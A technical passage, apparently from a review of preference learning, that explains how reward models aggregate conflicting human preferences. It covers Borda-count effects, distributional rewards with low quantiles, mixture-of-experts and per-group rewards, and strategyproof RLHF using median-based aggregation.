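The case for A is that a majority would choose it over either alternative. B also wins only because C is an option, even though everybody prefers B to C. Without C, A would beat B by 55 to 45.

The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of people rank A last. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice ½ and a last choice 0, B averages 0.725 and A averages 0.55.

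Whether B makes people better off on average depends on how much the majority likes it. Suppose everyone values their favourite gait at 1 and their least favourite at 0. B then has the higher average if the majority values it at more than 0.18, but the majority ranks the gaits A, B, C whether it values B at 0.05 or 0.95. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. In their example, half the people value an option at 3 and half at −1 in one case, and half value it at 1 and half at −3 in the other. If the alternative is worth 0 to everyone, the labels split evenly in both cases, although the option's average value is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. People might reveal how strong a preference is by how consistently they choose, but greater reliability and larger rewards affect the labels in the same way, as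 in the Boltzmann model.

The Borda winner can be a poor compromise. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option X at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values Z at 2. X beats each alternative by 60 to 40 and has the highest average value (6, compared with 2.8 for Y). But Y gets the highest fitted reward because it beats Z 90% of the time, which brings its average win rate to 65%, compared with 60% for X.

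The Borda count uses an option's position in each person's ranking instead of how much that person values it, which limits the influence of strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their preferences would remove information that matters enormously to a few applicants and only slightly inconveniences the others. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences risks favouring whoever holds the most extreme ones.

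The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value when annotators' deviations from that average are random, independent and have the same distribution for every option. Ordinary random error can meet these conditions, but two groups of annotators with opposite views on speed don't, because they disagree more about some gaits than others.

The mix of comparisons can also change which gait gets the highest reward. In the example with gaits A, B and C, two thirds of uniformly drawn comparisons involve C. If fewer than about 31% involved C, with half of those against A and half against B, the same crowd would give A the highest reward. In batch learning, the recordings determine which clips people can compare, so a dataset with few clips of a poor gait can lead to a different policy from one with many.

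*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) proves that once a group's share of the labels exceeds a certain threshold, the fitted reward ranks everything exactly as that group does. For the three gaits, the threshold is two thirds. If 67% of people ranked them A, B, C, the reward would rank them in that order, whatever the remaining third preferred.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit voting rules. A researcher could choose the rule explicitly by training a network to predict what share of people prefers one clip to another, and then applying a voting rule to these shares. Copeland's rule, for example, scores each option by how many others it beats by a majority, and would choose A. But these scores apply to whole clips, and a batch algorithm would still need a reward for each step.

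### A distribution over rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of values instead of a single number. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and the probability of preferring the first is

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. Neither needs to know who gave which label.

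A policy can then maximise a low quantile of the distribution instead of its mean. Suppose a fast walk has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a steady walk has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The 1% quantile lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at −0.17 for the fast walk and 0.37 for the steady one. A policy that maximises this quantile therefore picks the steady walk, which hardly anyone dislikes.

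To test this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, using 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary questions |
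|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution helped only when the researchers ranked the answers by a low quantile. With 187 pairs, the difference between 25.1% and 20.3% could be due to chance, but the drop to 13.4% is clear. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these rewards. In the original data, models could tell from the question whether to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, so the researchers made the hidden context stronger by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion.

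The method also estimates how much of the variation in value comes from the answers and how much from hidden context. In the version with means and deviations, the answers explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone, and 53% for the mixture.

A large standard deviation does not prove that people want different things, since mistakes and hard comparisons also increase it. If a policy maximises the 1% quantile, a few careless workers could therefore make it avoid a gait that nobody objects to. The formula also treats the values of two options as independent, even though the same person judges both.

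### Several reward models with routing

PrefMoE, the method of Yuan, Wang and colleagues, combines several reward models, called experts. A shared network first processes the states and actions in a clip. A router then gives each of four experts a weight that depends on the clip, and the reward at each step is the weighted average

r = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + g₃r₃ + g₄r₄

A penalty keeps the experts' average weights similar. Without it, one expert took over within 1,000 passes through the data.

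The researchers trained policies with IQL on the Uni-RLHF crowd labels for six locomotion datasets. The average score was 77.4 with one expert, 81.6 with two and 84.3 with four. In a large maze, it rose from 36.8 with one expert to 44.8 with four. On robot-arm tasks labelled by ten annotators, the average success rate was almost the same with one expert (73.4%) as with four (74.6%).

Yuan, Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to different experts learning different preferences. On one Hopper dataset, one expert seemed to reward a stable gait and another forward progress. But the router's only input is the clip, so PrefMoE gives a clip the same reward whether the annotator wants speed or an upright posture. It still fits a single total per clip with the Bradley–Terry loss, and a sufficiently flexible version would rank clips by Borda count, like any other single reward. The extra experts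 also make the network larger, and the researchers did not test a single expert of the same total size.

In a further test, they flipped some of the crowd's labels at random:

| Method | Score with no added flips | Score with 30% flipped | Average loss per extra 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 77.4 | 57.0 | 6.8 |
| PrefMoE, four experts | 84.3 | about 74 | 3.4 |
| RIME on fixed data | 67.3 | 59.8 | 2.5 |

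PrefMoE kept the highest score under random flips. These flips contain no alternative preferences for an expert to learn, so the result suggests that averaging several experts reduces the effect of errors. This could also explain part of the original gain.

A test that varied the number of annotators (10, 25, 50 or 100) is more relevant to differing preferences. PrefMoE scored about the same with any number, while the single-expert model scored almost the same as PrefMoE with ten annotators but did much worse as the number grew. This fits the researchers' explanation, but the paper doesn't say how they selected the annotators, and the published labels have no worker IDs. They also report using the same number of comparisons each time, which is puzzling because ten of the 100 workers would have supplied only about 200 of the 2,000 if everyone had done an equal share.

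In a medium-sized maze, PrefMoE scored 65.1 and a single expert scored 60.4, according to the researchers' table. In the text, however, they write that the single expert narrowly won, and they take this as a sign that routing helps only where annotators' criteria differ.

### One reward for each group

Training two policies could serve both the 70 workers who want speed and the 30 who want an upright walk. Training one for every person would be expensive and would leave very few labels for each reward. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, add that robots such as medical exoskeletons need regulatory approval, and validating a separate policy for each user would be a heavy burden. Their method, PREC, learns a few representative rewards, usually two to five, and one policy for each.

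PREC first trains a shared network to predict how each action changes the state, which requires no labels. It then assigns users to groups and learns the groups' rewards by alternating between two steps:

1. Assign each user to the group whose reward best predicts that user's labels.
2. Retrain each group's reward on its members' labels, and on everyone else's with a small weight.

The small weight, which Kim, Lee and colleagues call a leak, keeps groups with few members from overfitting. On Walker, the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 with the leak and 0.36 without it.

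Assigning a person to a group takes far fewer labels than learning that person's reward from scratch. If one group's reward gives a typical label from that person a probability of 0.7 and another's gives it 0.6, then 50 labels favour the first group by (0.7/0.6)⁵⁰, or about 2,200 to one, while five labels favour it by only about two to one.

The researchers simulated 30 users who cared to different degrees about three qualities of movement, such as energy use, posture and a regular gait. PREC grouped users by their true preferences more accurately than the other methods did, especially with five groups. It scored 0.54 out of a maximum of 1 on a standard measure of how well separated groups are. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had access to the three qualities themselves.

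When the labels were clean, PREC with three or five groups gave the highest average satisfaction in all four locomotion tasks, and also the highest satisfaction among the worst-off 30%. It beat a single shared policy, fully individual policies and Xue and colleagues' method. These advantages largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

The simulated users labelled single clips "good" or "bad" instead of comparing two clips. The grouping step could also use the Bradley–Terry probability, but good-or-bad labels fix the zero point of the reward, which comparisons do not. PREC needs to know which labels came from the same person, and a new user has to label some clips before joining a group. The reward fitted within each group is still a compromise, so a minority too small to form its own group gains little.

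### What everyone agrees on

People who want different things may still agree that a robot shouldn't hurt anyone. Lin and Brown model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty is large enough to outweigh any personal preference, everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. With unlimited labels, a single fitted reward will then also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

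That reward also contains the crowd's other preferences, which can interfere with a new task. If most annotators preferred Walker to stand still, adding their reward to a new reward for running would discourage running as well as falling. Lin and Brown therefore transfer behaviour instead of reward. They infer a short code for each annotator from their labels and learn a policy, or *skill*, for each code. For a new task, a second policy chooses among these skills at each step to maximise the task's own reward, which contains no safety penalty. If all the skills are safe, combining them should also be safe.

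They tested this on six simulated tasks, using recorded data for both stages. A score of 1 for task reward matches a method that was given the true safety penalty, and a score of 1 for violations matches a policy that ignored safety:

| Method | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus crowd reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
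| True safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The skill method's advantage over adding the rewards was larger when one group supplied ten times as many labels as the others. Its average scores changed by less than 0.02, while the scores from adding the rewards fell by at least 0.1 on average over a range of weights. However, in a task where the robot had to reach a target, one version of the skill method had more violations than adding the rewards with equal weights (0.17 against 0.10).

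All the labels were simulated, and each result is an average over only three runs. Random label flips hardly affected the task reward but made the policy less safe, so the method still depends on accurate labels for safety, the one thing everybody agrees on. It also requires a reward for the new task, which many batch problems lack.

The next table compares what each kind of policy maximises and what this would mean for the 30 workers who want an upright walk:

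| Approach | What the policy maximises | Result for the 30 workers |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | A reward that ranks clips by Borda count | Probably the fast walk |
| Distribution, low quantile | The value to those who like the behaviour least | A walk that few people dislike |
| PrefMoE | A blend of several rewards | The same walk as everyone else |
| PREC | The reward of the user's group | An upright walk, if they form a group |
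| Skills from shared preferences | A new task's reward, using only learned skills | No falls, if everyone objects to them |

### Exaggerating to get one's way

Annotators who know that their labels influence a shared policy may have a reason to misreport their preferences. Unlike the hostile annotators of the previous section, they don't want the policy to fail. In the example with three gaits, B wins because everyone prefers it to C. If about two thirds of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 55%, and A would win.

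*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in batch learning. Each annotator has a personal reward, which is a weighted sum of known features, and the goal is a policy with the highest average return across annotators. A strategic annotator answers every comparison as if they had a different reward. A method is *strategyproof* if no annotator can gain this way, whatever the others report.

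Methods that fit each annotator's reward and maximise the average are not strategyproof. Suppose gait a scores ½ for speed and ½ for uprightness, while gait b scores ¾ and 0. Worker 1 cares only about speed and worker 2 only about uprightness:

| | Gait a | Gait b |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Worker 2's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Worker 1's value when pretending to dislike uprightness | 0 | 0.75 |
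| Reported total | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Worker 1 gets gait b by pretending and gains 0.25, while worker 2 loses 0.50. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximising the return of the worst-off annotator instead of the average does not prevent this kind of manipulation.

A single annotator can do much more damage if the others' preferences are mild. Say ten workers each value a steady gait at 1 and a strange one at 0, while an eleventh values the steady gait at 0 and the strange one at 0.01. If the eleventh answers as though the strange gait were worth 11, it wins by 11 to 10, and the group's actual total value is 0.01 instead of 10. This kind of exaggeration is easy under the Bradley–Terry model, because a worker who answers with complete consistency, even on close comparisons, appears to have an extremely strong preference.

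### Why honesty can be expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average return, however many labels it has. They assume returns are scaled so that the best average is about 1, which makes the worst-case suboptimality at least (k − 1)/k.

The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a deterministic voting rule can produce at least three winners and nobody can gain by misreporting, one fixed voter, the dictator, must always get their way. With ten annotators, the dictator's favourite gait might be worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to the other nine, while another gait is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The rule picks the dictator's favourite, with an average value of about 0.1 instead of nearly 1. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem in the worst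 case.

This is a worst case, and a dictator with typical tastes would do much less harm. An and Du note that the theorem also applies to voting rules learned by neural networks. Training such a rule against simulated manipulation can make successful attacks rarer but can't prevent them all.

### The pessimistic median

A median is much harder to manipulate than an average. If five annotators' weights for speed are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3. The annotator at 10 could claim 1,000 without changing the median. If the annotator at 4 claimed 0, the median would fall to 2, further from what that person wants.

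Kleine Buening and colleagues turn this idea into a batch method:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each annotator's labels.
2. Put a confidence set around each annotator's weights.
3. Take the median of each weight across annotators, for every combination of values in the confidence sets.
4. Choose the policy with the highest return under the least favourable of these medians.

The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the average features the possible policies can produce form a box, so that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on the sign of that feature's median weight, and annotators gain nothing by misreporting one feature to influence another.

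This is a strong assumption for Walker, where a faster gait may have to be less upright. It also rules out the manipulation in the table above, because some policy could combine a speed of ¾ with an uprightness of ½ and satisfy both workers. Workers can then disagree only about whether a feature is good or bad.

With perfectly estimated weights, the method is exactly strategyproof. With n labels per annotator and d features, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which gives annotators some room to gain by misreporting. Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

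| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Annotator's gain from misreporting | κ√(d/n) |
| Suboptimality of the policy | √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n) |

Here κ measures how poorly an annotator's comparisons cover the set of all possible policies, and κ* measures how poorly they cover the best policy. The first bound requires coverage of every policy because a misreport could lead to almost any of them.

Because of the factor k in the second bound, larger crowds need more labels per person for the same guarantee. For 100 annotators and ten features, with κ* and the constants set to 1, the term k√(d/n) is about 71 when each person labels 20 comparisons. Reducing it to 1 would take 100,000 labels per person. The bound is probably loose, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments that show how the method performs with realistic numbers of labels.

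The other term, √(d/k), shrinks as the crowd grows, on the assumption that the median approaches the average. This assumption holds if preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, but the proof also uses it for skewed preferences, where it fails. Suppose 70% of annotators give uprightness a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.23, so an upright walk is better for the group overall. But the median is −0.1 however many people take part, so the policy makes Walker stoop as much as possible. Using the median limits the influence of exaggerated preferences, but also of preferences that really are strong.
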